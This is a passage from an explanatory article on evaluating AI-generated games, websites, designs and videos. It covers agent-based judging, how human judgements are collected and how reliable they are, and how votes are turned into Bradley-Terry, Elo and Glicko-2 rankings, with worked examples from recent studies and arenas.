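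A judge then received the request, the code and the recordings of both sites, and predicted the user's vote. It judged every pair twice, with the sites in opposite orders, to cancel out any bias toward the first one.

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with voters on 65.6% of pairs when judging from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with step-by-step interaction as well. The last gain, 1.5 points, equals about 103 of the 6,858 pairs. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, no kind of added evidence made a significant difference. Chi and colleagues suspect that Luna reads code very well but makes poor use of pictures.

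They also trained a smaller model on 20,160 earlier votes, and with interaction it agreed with voters just over 70% of the time. In a separate test without code, versions of this model reached 67.95% with random actions, 69.03% with planned ones and 70.07% with step-by-step ones. Random clicking is therefore a reasonable choice for a small budget, though it works poorly for games.

Interaction helped more with questions that had definite answers. The researchers took 222 versions of games that people had built with AI agents and turned the users' complaints into 412 requirements. For example, a complaint about falling through platforms became the requirement that the player can stand on them. People checked the results, which were 323 unmet requirements and 89 met ones.

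GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the requirements with an accuracy of 77.0% from code alone and 81.6% when it could also play the game. These are averages that weight broken and working requirements equally. Most of the gain came from the broken requirements, where accuracy rose from 63.0% to 71.1%, while accuracy on the working ones rose from 91.0% to 92.1%. If every requirement counted equally, the overall rise would be larger, from about 69% to 76%. When the agent had to find the faults itself, without a list, it did poorly whether or not it could play the game.

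Playing the game also helped an agent fix it. After five attempts, GPT-5.6 Luna had repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements when it could play the game, compared with 55.4% when it could only read the code.

Seven of the nine authors list an affiliation with Arena, whose votes are the study's standard of correctness. The company benefits if people treat those votes as a good measure of quality, and the study doesn't test whether they are. But the researchers released 6,390 of the pairs, so others can check most of the data.

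### Why the gains are small

The agent hardly played the games, because the software froze each game while the agent was thinking and ran it for at most half a second per action. 30 actions therefore gave no more than 15 seconds of play, while the median voter spent 188 seconds on the two sites together. A fault in the second level of the frog game could easily decide a person's vote, but the agent might never get that far.

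The agent's skill mattered too. On a set of 3,327 game pairs, the researchers replaced recordings made by GPT-5.4 Mini with ones by a weaker agent, and agreement with voters fell by about three points. Part of the drop could have come from the judging model having learned from Mini's recordings. An agent that plays badly can also mistake its own failure for a fault in the game. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent testing websites often missed working features because it couldn't operate them. That agent did no better than judges that had only code and a screenshot, although newer agents are much more capable.

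What voters see first may also decide many of the votes. In another experiment on game pairs, a model that saw only the first frame of each recording, with no code, agreed with voters 64.37% of the time. Agreement rose to 67.84% with four frames and only to 69.29% with all 26. The selection of pairs probably reduced the gains as well, because the researchers excluded sites that failed to build, which are some of the cases where running a site is most informative.

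But much of the remaining 30% of disagreement is probably not due to errors by the judge, because people disagree with the voters too. Li and colleagues had two experts rejudge 100 pairs from an earlier Arena site. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with each other 91.3% of the time but with the original voter only 77.4% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 65.0% and 53.0%.

A simple calculation shows how noisy votes hide improvements in a judge. Suppose that one site in each pair is really better, that a voter picks it 80% of the time, which is roughly what the experts' figures imply, and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the voter's. If the judge picks the better site with probability q, it agrees with the voter with probability:

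0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

Even a perfect judge would agree with only 80% of the votes. A judge that agrees with 65.6% of them is right 76% of the time, and one that agrees with 69.1% is right about 82%. So a 3.5-point rise in agreement would reflect a rise of about 6 points in the judge's real accuracy. The 80% is only a rough guide, since Chi and colleagues used newer websites and excluded hasty votes.

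If the calculation is about right, voters account for a large share of the disagreement. Some of them clicked carelessly, but others had tastes or purposes that no recording shows, such as wanting a frog game simple enough for a four-year-old. An expert or AI judge comparing the same pair later has no information about what the voter had in mind.

The rest is a real gap between AI judges and people. Experts in Li and colleagues' study used checklists to label 654 pairs. Human judges matched those labels 84.56% of the time, compared with 70.34% for the best AI judge. The AI judges date from 2025 and had no good way of using the websites, so the gap may have narrowed since.

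### Choosing the actions

An evaluator comparing games or websites has to decide who or what chooses the actions, because each option favours different models. A fixed script takes the same actions on every page, so it can miss what is unusual about one. A demonstration by the maker shows the game at its best. An agent that explores freely may find a flaw in one game and overlook the same flaw in another.

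Combining the last two tests more of the game. The maker's trace can show that the game is playable to the end, and an agent or a person can then look for faults that the trace doesn't reveal. Every game should get the same number of seconds of play rather than the same number of actions, since 30 clicks may be enough for a bakery's website but not for a platform game.

A tester also needs a way to record that it couldn't check a requirement. Chi and colleagues let their judge label each requirement as working, broken or unverifiable. With only the first two labels, an agent that can't time a jump onto a lily pad has to guess whether the pad is solid. If many requirements were labeled unverifiable, the evaluator would need an agent that plays better before comparing the games.

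## Collecting human judgements

Before collecting any votes, an evaluator has to decide whose choice counts and what to ask. Suppose two models each design a poster for a swimming school's beginner classes, one bold and spare, the other crowded with cartoon fish. A graphic designer might choose the first, a passer-by the second, and a parent whichever one shows the price.

### Professionals, the public or the intended users

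Professionals know the work and notice faults that others miss. For *Creativity Benchmark*, 678 people who work in advertising and marketing made 11,012 blind comparisons of marketing ideas. The study used professionals because members of the public often can't tell whether an idea is original or suits a brand. American professionals favoured OpenAI's o3, while those in Britain and Australia ranked it lower and tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. Some of these national differences may be due to chance, because the models were so close overall that the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time.

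Professionals are also expensive. In *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues had ten designers compare posters, logos and other designs by four image models. The designers cost about $90 an hour and worked 13 to 16 hours each, for a total of roughly $13,000.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. For *DesignPref* (2025), Peng, Bigham and Wu asked 20 professional designers to choose between the same 600 pairs of app screens. On average, two designers made the same choice 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.25.

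Public raters are cheaper and more numerous, and they suit questions about what people like at a glance. But they may not care about what matters in use, like the 3D Arena voters who ignored badly arranged polygons. Single ratings from untrained people can also be very noisy. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), listeners rated how salty, sweet, bitter or sour pieces of music sounded, and the reliability of their ratings (alpha) was 0.15 in Japan, 0.19 in Argentina and 0.10 in Italy.

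Only parents can say whether the swimming poster would make them sign up a child. They are harder to recruit than designers on a freelance site, but asking some parents is safer than relying on designers to guess what parents would like. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, tested a similar kind of guessing on 95 women, most of them psychology students. Half rated abstract paintings by their own taste, and half by what they thought other people would like. Personal taste, as opposed to taste the group shared, accounted for 74% of the stable differences between ratings in the first group and still for 68% in the second. Designers with years of client work may be better than these students at setting their own taste aside.

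### Choices, scores and marks on the picture

Pairwise choices avoid the problem of judges using a scale differently, but asking how much better the winner is brings it back. Peng and colleagues offered four answers, from "A much better" to "B much better". One designer chose a "much better" answer 0.17% of the time and another 93.67% of the time. Counting the strength of each preference as well as its direction lowered agreement (alpha) from 0.25 to 0.10. *WorldJen* also collects strengths, on a three-level scale. Strengths can help show which of one judge's choices were close, but they may not be comparable between judges.

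Scores work better than comparisons for faults that anyone can check. In *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of video with sound, judges compare two clips to decide which voice sounds more natural, but they score any writing on screen as good, OK or poor. If the on-screen writing in both clips were gibberish, judges comparing them would record a tie, and readers would not learn that both had failed.

How a question is asked can matter more than the choice between scores and comparisons. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues asked the same six trained people to judge AI pictures in several ways. Agreement (alpha) was 0.39 when they scored visible flaws from 1 to 5, and 0.82 when they painted over the flawed areas and the researchers used the painted share of the picture as the score. For writing inside a picture,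 alpha was 0.63 for a yes-or-no question about whether it was correct, 0.81 for a 1-to-5 score, and 0.89 for marking each word.

The results for painted areas probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Judges can agree closely about the area of a flaw without agreeing about how much it matters. For example, a sixth finger covers few pixels but ruins a portrait. The word-by-word result is more convincing because a misspelt word is simply wrong.

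Some questions fail because judges lack the knowledge to answer them. Six judges answered "unsure" 63% of the time when asked whether a picture showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named thing. That fell to 2.5% when the output appeared beside three reference pictures.

### One question or several

A single overall question lets judges weigh everything together, and works best when it describes a real decision. For *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), 12 designers compared sets of designs and chose the set they would hand to the client. They preferred the Design Anything system to OpenDesign in 82% of comparisons. Against JarvisHub, they preferred Design Anything in 51% of comparisons and JarvisHub in 37%, with 12% ties. We can't tell from these percentages what was wrong with OpenDesign's work.

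Separate questions about each criterion can explain a judge's overall preference, but a judge who loves a poster may also give its lettering and colours higher marks. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by collecting judgements of each of their nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography, on a different set of 80 prompts. Agreement varied by criterion, and typography and layout accuracy carried about twice as much shared signal as colour harmony. Because nobody judged the same poster on two criteria, the data can't show whether good lettering and good colours go together.

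Judges also need a way to say that neither output is better. Peng and colleagues left out a neutral option to draw out slight preferences, but this forces judges who have none to pick at random. A single "tie" button records two excellent videos and two broken ones in the same way. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a test of reasoning through video, most videos failed their task completely, so the researchers counted ties between failures separately from ties between good videos. Judges in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) can answer "both good" or "both bad" on each question. *Creativity Benchmark* also has a "not sure" button, which separates judges who don't know from those who have no preference.

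Raters rarely choose these tie buttons. In *MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-shot videos, only 40 of 600 judgements were ties. The ranking formula determines how ties are counted.

Asking judges to explain their choices is slow but useful. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of the designers to explain their earlier choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. This took each designer about three hours, or 1.7 minutes per reason. Some liked light, neutral screens because they felt trustworthy, while others thought dark ones looked more premium. People may invent a reason after choosing, so reasons are better evidence of faults that an evaluator can check, such as a missing price, than of why a judge liked a colour. Asking only about pairs that divide the judges saves time.

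### Keeping judges blind, rested and close to the prompt

When judges compare unlabelled human and AI work, they can still guess who made each piece, and their guesses may be related to which pieces they like. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people said whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. People called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while others called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The study can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a person had made it, or thought so because they liked it.

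Comparisons between AI models may also be affected when judges guess which model made an output, since some models have a recognisable style. *Creativity Benchmark* revealed model names after participants had voted and showed each person a provisional ranking after 15 votes. This encourages people to continue, but it also teaches them each model's style. It is safer to reveal names only at the end, after asking judges which model they think made each output. If they guess better than chance, the blinding has partly failed. The evaluator should also remove watermarks and randomise which output goes on the left.

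Judges may tire because the number of pairs grows quickly. In *OmniVR* (2026), a study of restoring old film, 12 media professionals each compared six methods on 129 clips. That made 1,935 pairs per judge and, with four questions per pair, 7,740 answers. Peng and colleagues planned their 600 comparisons to take about 90 minutes, or nine seconds each, which is enough for a first impression of an app screen but not for much checking. Zhu and colleagues instead spread the work over a week and advised spending about two minutes on each prompt. Short sessions reduce fatigue, and a random order spreads its effects about equally across models. An evaluator can also repeat some early pairs near the end to see whether the answers change.

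Judges who forget the prompt judge the picture alone. Zhu and colleagues showed designers the prompt by itself for up to 20 seconds, then kept it beside the pictures. *WorldJen* shows the full prompt when the judge hovers over a tag, which keeps the screen clear but makes the prompt easier to ignore. *AVGen-Bench* displays the exact lines that the characters should speak, so that judges can check them word by word.

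### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Hopkins and colleagues combined many of these choices in the Human Creativity Benchmark, published in June 2026. They first surveyed 50 freelance creatives, who described exploring with AI tools, then making prototypes, then refining work for clients. The benchmark follows the same three stages, called ideation, mockup and refinement. Later prompts build on earlier ones, so a refinement prompt asks for a specific edit to a nearly finished design.

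The evaluation covers five kinds of work: advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages (the pages visitors see first on a website) and desktop apps. It compared four models in each. The 28 judges came from 13 countries and worked in the field they judged. For each of 93 prompts, they compared the models' outputs in all six possible pairs and explained what influenced their choices, then rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal. The models appeared under code names in random positions, and the prompt and reference pictures stayed on the screen.

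Judges agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal, as the researchers had predicted. The scales also measured different strengths. For nearly finished advertising images, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Image scored almost the same on adherence (4.00 and 4.03) but differed on appeal (3.90 and 2.97). Usability seemed to act as a threshold. At the refinement stage, outputs that scored 5 for usability finished in the top two 84% of the time, compared with 10% of those that scored 1.

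The ratings aren't fully independent of the choices, though. Judges saw their own ranking of the four outputs before they began rating, and may have wanted their scores to match it.

The table shows which model won the largest share of its comparisons at each stage, for four of the five kinds of work.

| Work | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing pages | Claude Opus 4.6 (80%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (69%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (60%) |
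| Product videos | Veo 3.1 (61%) | Kling 3.0 Pro (61%) | Grok Imagine (56%) |
| Advertising images | GPT Image 1.5 (58%) | GPT Image 1.5 (66%) | GPT Image 1.5 and Seedream 4.5 (58%) |
| Brand images | GPT Image 1.5 (63%) | Gemini 3 Pro Image (63%) | Gemini 3 Pro Image (66%) |

For desktop apps, Claude Opus 4.6 finished first most often in the first two stages and GPT-5.3 Codex in the last. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that no model led all three stages in any field. GPT Image 1.5 came close, leading two stages of advertising images and tying for the lead in the third. However, in another table in the paper, which appears to count how often each model finished first, Gemini 3 Pro Image leads all three stages for brand images.

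The finding is also fairly weak evidence that different stages need different models. If four models were equally good and chance decided the leader at each stage, the same model would lead all three stages only once in 16 tries. In six of the 15 combinations of field and stage, the four models' ratings didn't differ significantly. Veo 3.1's results are better evidence. It won 61% of its comparisons at the ideation stage but 39% at refinement, and judges complained that it added new elements when the prompt asked for a small edit.

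### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

Kendall's W, the study's agreement score, is calculated from rankings. Suppose five designers rank four swimming posters, with 1 for the best.

| Judge | Poster A | Poster B | Poster C | Poster D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

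If the designers had no taste in common, the sums would all be close to the average, 12.5. The actual sums differ from it by 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Squaring these differences and adding them gives S = 45. With m judges and n outputs, the largest possible value of S is m²(n³ − n)/12, which here is 25 × 60/12 = 125. W is the ratio of the two:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)) = 45/125 = 0.36

Four of the five designers put poster A first, so there can be a clear winner even when Kendall's W is 0.36. But five judges who ranked at random would average a W of 1/5, or 0.2, rather than 0, because with so few judges the posters' rank sums differ by chance.

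| Work | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

Hopkins and colleagues don't give their formula for Kendall's W. If they calculated W for each prompt and averaged the results, the judges of landing pages at the mockup stage agreed only slightly more than random rankers would. The average correlation between two judges' rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of judges. Between the first stage and the last, this correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.44 for advertising images and falls from 0.36 to 0.17 for landing pages.

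The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings of each model at each stage. Of these 60 values, 37 are below 0.2 and 12 are negative, which means less agreement than expected by chance. Similar quality within each model's outputs may partly explain this. If one model's landing pages are all about equally good, small personal differences between judges dominate the result. The low values therefore don't prove that the judges were careless, but they make the ratings a poor basis for separating similar models.

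Besides its small panels and single output per prompt, the study is limited by the researchers' commercial interest. Most of them work at Contra, which runs a network of freelance creatives and, according to its announcement of Contra Labs, connects them with AI teams that are training models. A finding that professional taste is varied and valuable suits Contra's business. In an earlier description of the project, *Human Creativity Benchmark*, Contra also promised a scale for originality, but the published study has none, which is a loss particularly at the ideation stage.

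Contra released its data, but the file has 3,174 pairwise choices and the paper reports 5,940. The analysis may have counted each choice twice, once for each model. The shares of first places in the paper fit 495 completed rankings, and at six choices per ranking that makes 2,970, exactly half of 5,940. The 3,174 choices in the file would make 529 rankings, perhaps because it includes incomplete responses that the researchers dropped. If this is right, no data is missing, but the results come from about 3,000 choices rather than 6,000.

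### Error or taste

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement between judges as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when it comes from the judges' own beliefs and experience. Evaluators should average out noise, but averaging differences in taste can be misleading, because a poster that half of parents love and half dislike gets the same score as one that everybody finds dull. Hopkins and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between professionals is a matter of taste.

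The most direct way to tell whether judges are careless or have different tastes is to ask each judge twice. Careless judges will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, but judges with different tastes will repeat their own answers. In the study by Leder and colleagues, women rated the same 100 abstract paintings twice, a week apart. Each woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average, while the correlation between two different women was about 0.2. For the attractiveness of faces, the figures were 0.80 and about 0.5. So taste in abstract art was mostly personal, though not perfectly stable. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports a similar pattern. Listeners' ratings correlated at 0.49 with their own earlier ones, and between 59% and 75% of the stable variation was personal taste.

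A simple calculation shows why agreement alone can't settle the question. Suppose every judge has a real preference in each pair but sometimes reports the wrong one, and gives the same answer twice on a share s of pairs. If two judges' real preferences match on a share t of pairs, they will agree on this share:

t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − s)

The designers in *DesignPref* agreed on 62.4% of pairs. How much of their disagreement comes from taste depends on how consistently each designer would answer if shown the same pairs again. If they would repeat 90% of their own answers, their real preferences match on about 66% of pairs, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste. If they would repeat only 70%, their preferences match on 81%. If they would repeat 62.4%, their preferences are identical and all of the disagreement comes from error.

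The Human Creativity Benchmark doesn't report asking any judge twice, so it can't separate the two. But the judges' written comments support the researchers' reading, since some said they had chosen by personal taste.

When judges answer only once, other evidence can help explain why they disagree. Peng and colleagues trained programs to predict each designer's choices. Programs trained on one designer's answers did better than programs trained on everyone's, even with one-twentieth as many examples. Random errors can't be learned, so part of the disagreement must come from lasting habits or tastes. When Eldesokey and colleagues had the same judges look at the same pictures and mark flaws instead of scoring them, much of the disagreement about flaws disappeared, so that part was not a matter of taste.

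A large panel's average can be very stable even when its members have little taste in common. If the correlation between two judges is r, the reliability of the average of k judges is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.2, the reliability of the average rating is 0.56 with five judges, 0.80 with 16 and 0.92 with 48, which is about the size of each of Leder and colleagues' groups. The study also reports a reliability of 0.92 for the paintings. Another group of similar people would therefore give nearly the same average ratings, but this reliability is little help in predicting whether any one of them would like a given painting.

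An evaluator can check whether judges are consistent with themselves, with little extra work, by repeating about a tenth of the pairs a few days later, with the sides swapped and without telling the judges. If the gap is too short, people remember their answers. If it is too long, their standards may change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one judge re-rated pictures after six months and agreed with the earlier ratings only moderately, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers found that the judge had become better at noticing errors in how the pictures represented people, and that the disagreement didn't come from ambiguity in the pictures.

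## Turning votes into a ranking

The simplest ranking sorts models by the share of comparisons they won. This works if every pair of models is compared equally often, as in the Human Creativity Benchmark, but that is rare in public arenas. A fair ranking has to account for the strength of each model's opponents, because a model compared mostly with weak ones might win 70% of its votes while a better model compared only with strong ones wins 50%.

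### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a solution in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single positive number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A wins a vote between them is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A's strength is 2 and B's is 1, A should win two votes in three. Strengths of 20 and 10 would predict the same result, because A's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths, a/b.

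Odds multiply along a chain. If A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 3 to 1 odds of beating C, then A should have 6 to 1 odds of beating C, or an 86% chance, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Real votes never fit the formula exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. At the best fit, each model's predicted total of wins across all its opponents equals its actual total.

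The Elo scale turns these ratios into differences that are easier to read:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

The 400 is a convention, and the constant can be anything. Putting the ratings into the first formula gives the chance of a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Solving for the gap between the ratings, where w is A's win rate against B, gives:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

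In the example above, A is 120 points ahead of B and B is 191 ahead of C, so A is 311 ahead of C.

The first-stage product videos of the Human Creativity Benchmark are a good worked example. Hopkins and colleagues published win rates for this stage that are all consistent with 36 votes per pair of models, so readers can recover the win counts and refit the ratings. The ratings below have an average of 1000.

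| Model | Wins out of 108 | Win rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 66 | 61.1% | 1059 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 55 | 50.9% | 1005 |
| Grok Imagine | 50 | 46.3% | 980 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 45 | 41.7% | 956 |

Veo beat Seedance in 22 of their 36 votes, or 61.1%, which is also Veo's overall win rate. Those votes alone would put Veo about 78 points ahead. The fitted gap is 103 points because the fit also uses votes against Kling and Grok, where Veo did better than Seedance.

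### Updating ratings after each vote

The original Elo system doesn't fit all the results at once. It adjusts both ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. With K at 32, a model rated 1000 gains about 20 points for beating one rated 1100, but only about 12 for beating one rated 900.

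The order of the votes affects Elo ratings. Suppose two models both start at 1000 and each wins one vote against the other. The model that wins first ends on about 998.5, and the other on 1001.5. Favouring recent results makes sense in chess because players improve, but an AI model normally stays the same from one vote to the next. For this reason, many arenas now use Bradley-Terry and show the results on an Elo scale. *Ranking*, which explains the method used by TTS Arena, a site for comparing synthetic voices, notes that the site's fit covers the entire vote history and doesn't depend on vote order.

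Glicko-2, another way to update ratings, keeps two extra numbers for each competitor. The first, rating deviation, measures how reliable the rating is, according to RankHub's *Methodology*. It shrinks as the competitor plays more and grows when the competitor is inactive. The second, volatility, measures how consistently the competitor performs.

The 95% range is the rating plus or minus about two deviations, so a model rated 1500 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true rating between 1400 and 1600. Glicko-2 also gives less weight to results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. A 200-point lead normally predicts a 76% chance of winning, but if the opponent's deviation is 300, the prediction falls to 70%. NVIDIA's *Arena*, a tool for comparing the outputs of models under development, ranks the models with Glicko-2 and calculates their ranges from the deviations.

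Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several rating systems on two sets of crowdsourced votes about AI models, one of them from Chatbot Arena. They gave each system part of the votes and checked how well its ranking matched the win rates in the rest. Glicko tended to be the most consistent, especially when some models had many more votes than others. Tracking volatility, or how much a competitor's skill fluctuates, is less useful for AI models than for chess players, though it could help if a company quietly changes the model behind a product.

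### When one number isn't enough

All these systems give each model a single strength score that applies to every prompt and judge. Suppose three judges rank videos by models A, B and C.

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three judges prefer model A to B by two votes to one, B to C by two to one, and C to A by two to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Each model has three wins and three losses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strengths and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one model in each pair won 67% of the votes. The cycle comes from differences in taste between judges who were each careful and consistent.

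In a circle like this, how often each pair is shown can decide the ranking. Suppose the winner of each pair takes 70% of the votes, and a site shows A against B 900 times but each of the other pairs only 100 times. The best fit then puts A 61 points above C, even though C beats A 70% of the time, because A's many wins against B outweigh its fewer losses to C.

An evaluator can check for this by comparing the predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one. In the product videos, the largest gap was for Kling against Seedance, where Kling won 63.9% of the votes and the fit predicts 57.0%. With 36 votes per pair, chance alone often produces a gap that large, so there is no sign of a circle.

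A model's strength can also vary with the type of prompt. Veo's win rate fell from 61% in the first stage, which asked for ideas, to 39% in the last, which asked for small edits. Over the same stages, Seedance's first places rose from seven in 36 rankings to 12. A benchmark with three idea prompts for every editing prompt would therefore give Veo a win rate of about 55%, one with the opposite mix would give it about 45%, and each figure would be accurate for its own mix of prompts.

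Separate rankings for each kind of prompt avoid the problem, but each ranking has fewer votes. Another solution is to add a term to the formula to account for something that affects the votes. Arena, the company behind Code Arena and Chatbot Arena, does this in its style-controlled rankings, according to *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's introduction to its ranking software. A site for 3D objects could use the same method to estimate how much voters favour coloured objects over bare shapes, and subtract that advantage from the ratings.

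### How many votes are enough

Veo's 22 wins out of 36 against Seedance could easily be luck. With n votes, the usual 95% range for a win rate w is:

w ± 1.96 × √(w × (1 − w) / n)

For 22 out of 36, the range runs from about 45% to 77%. On the Elo scale, that is from 33 points behind Seedance to 210 points ahead. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

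Veo won 66 of 108 votes overall, which suggests a true win rate between 52% and 70%. That range is probably too narrow, because the 108 votes come from only 36 rankings, and a judge who puts Veo's video first gives it three wins at once.

To plan a study, an evaluator can calculate how many votes it takes to detect a given difference. The table gives the number of direct votes needed between two models, assuming the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

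| True win rate | Elo gap | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 70% | 147 | about 47 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes.

These figures assume that every vote is independent, which is rarely true. Someone who loves slow, cinematic shots may pick the same model every time, so their thirtieth vote adds much less information than their first. If each person casts m votes and r is the correlation between votes by the same person, the number of votes is worth only:

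n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose 26 people cast 30 votes each, and the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.1. The 780 votes then carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, which is enough to detect a 60% win rate but not a 55% one.

Ten thousand votes on a single pair of cat videos would precisely measure people's preference between those two videos, but would show almost nothing about which model makes better videos. The 36 votes on Veo and Seedance probably came from six judges voting on the same six prompts. If so, the result depends on only six videos from each model, since each made one video per prompt.

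Resampling gives a better error range. A program draws judges and prompts at random from the study, allowing repeats, and fits the ranking again. After a thousand rounds, the spread of each model's rating shows how much that rating depends on the study's choice of judges and prompts.

### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model predicts only wins and losses, so evaluators have to decide how to treat ties. *Game-Creation-Agents* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Chinese company Tencent, shows that this choice can change a result a lot. The study compared a system in which eight AI agents work together to build a browser game from a written request with OpenGame, an open-source system. The comparison used 20 requests, including Minesweeper, a platformer and a fighting game.

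Ten people each judged all 20 pairs of games without knowing which system had made each game. They preferred Tencent's game 86 times and OpenGame's 55 times, and had no preference 59 times. Tencent's win rate is 43% if it is calculated over all 200 judgments, 61% if ties are excluded, and 58% if each tie counts as half a win.

| Treatment of the 59 ties | Tencent's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
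| Leave them out (86 of 141) | 61.0% | 78 |
| Count each as half a win (115.5 of 200) | 57.8% | 54 |
| Count only outright preferences (86 of 200) | 43.0% | none |

All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 61.0% covers only people who had a preference. The 57.8% is also roughly what the study would have found if it had forced everyone to choose and the undecided people had picked at random. The 43.0% is the share of all answers in which someone preferred Tencent's game. It has no Elo equivalent, because putting it into the formula would suggest that Tencent's system lost.

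An extension of Bradley-Terry gives ties their own formula, with a parameter for how often judges call a tie between equally strong models. With only two systems, it puts them 78 points apart, the same as when ties are left out, and gives the tie rate separately. This is better than combining the two into one score, since a 78-point lead means less to a user if 30% of people have no preference between the games.

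Zhou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.011, so a split at least as uneven as 86 to 55 would be rare if the systems were equally good. But the test treats the 141 votes as independent, although they cover only 20 pairs of games, with about seven votes per pair. If the correlation between votes on the same pair were 0.2, the 141 votes would carry as much information as about 64 independent ones, and the p-value would rise to about 0.08. The study doesn't report this correlation, so the lead is likely real but less certain than the reported p-value implies.

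People also rated each game from 1 to 5. Tencent's largest lead was for art and presentation, 3.57 to 3.03, but an automatic judge had scored OpenGame slightly higher there, 0.827 to 0.797. People rated the two almost equally, at 3.33 and 3.29, on showing the player what is going on, such as the score and the result of each action.

### How the arenas rank models now

Arena's text-to-video ranking, one of the largest, covered 983,988 votes on 51 models by 1 December 2026 (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was first with 1,541 points, and Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash was second with 1,514. Under the formula, this 27-point lead gives the first model only a 54% chance of winning a vote between the two.

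Arena calculates its ratings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with software that anyone can download. The software gives extra weight to models with few votes, because vote counts vary widely. Among Arena's top 12 video models in May 2026, one had 6,266 votes and another had 108,058.

Some models appear more often than others, and this is partly deliberate. Under a policy from LMArena (2025), new models appeared five times as often as ordinary ones until they had 3,000 votes. The ten highest-rated models appeared three times as often, to give visitors a better experience.

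Next to each rating, Arena publishes a rank spread, the best and worst ranks the model could have given every model's error range. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire range is above this model's range. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose range extends above the bottom of this model's range.

For example, in the ranking that Arena published on 6 March 2026, a Google model led with a rating of 1381 ± 16. Five other models had ranges that reached above 1365, the bottom of its range, so its rank spread was 1 to 6. The model in sixth place, from xAI, had a spread of 1 to 10, despite having 33,739 votes.

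The rank spread is conservative. Two 95% ranges can overlap a little even when a direct test would find a significant difference, and the worst rank is calculated as if every rival were at the top of its range at once. This is reasonable for a public ranking because readers tend to make too much of small gaps.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a separate video arena with much tighter control. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the public can vote, but only votes from the company's own screened evaluators count. These evaluators must watch each video for at least eight seconds before voting. About one comparison in five is a test with an agreed answer, and the company throws out all the votes from any session that fails.

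Arena's users write their own prompts, while Artificial Analysis uses a fixed set of 1,000 for videos with sound. It sorts them by ten uses, such as advertising and animation, and ten abilities, such as physics and lip-syncing, and samples evenly from all the combinations. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes every hour, with Kling 3.0 Pro's rating fixed at 1000. It calculates a range of positions for each model by simulating the whole ranking many times.

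Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its error ranges treat every vote as independent and may be slightly too narrow. It also drops prompts that no longer separate the models. This reduces the number of votes needed, but it probably makes the gaps look larger than people would notice in everyday use. If two models do equally well on simple requests and those requests are removed, the remaining votes will mostly show where the models differ.

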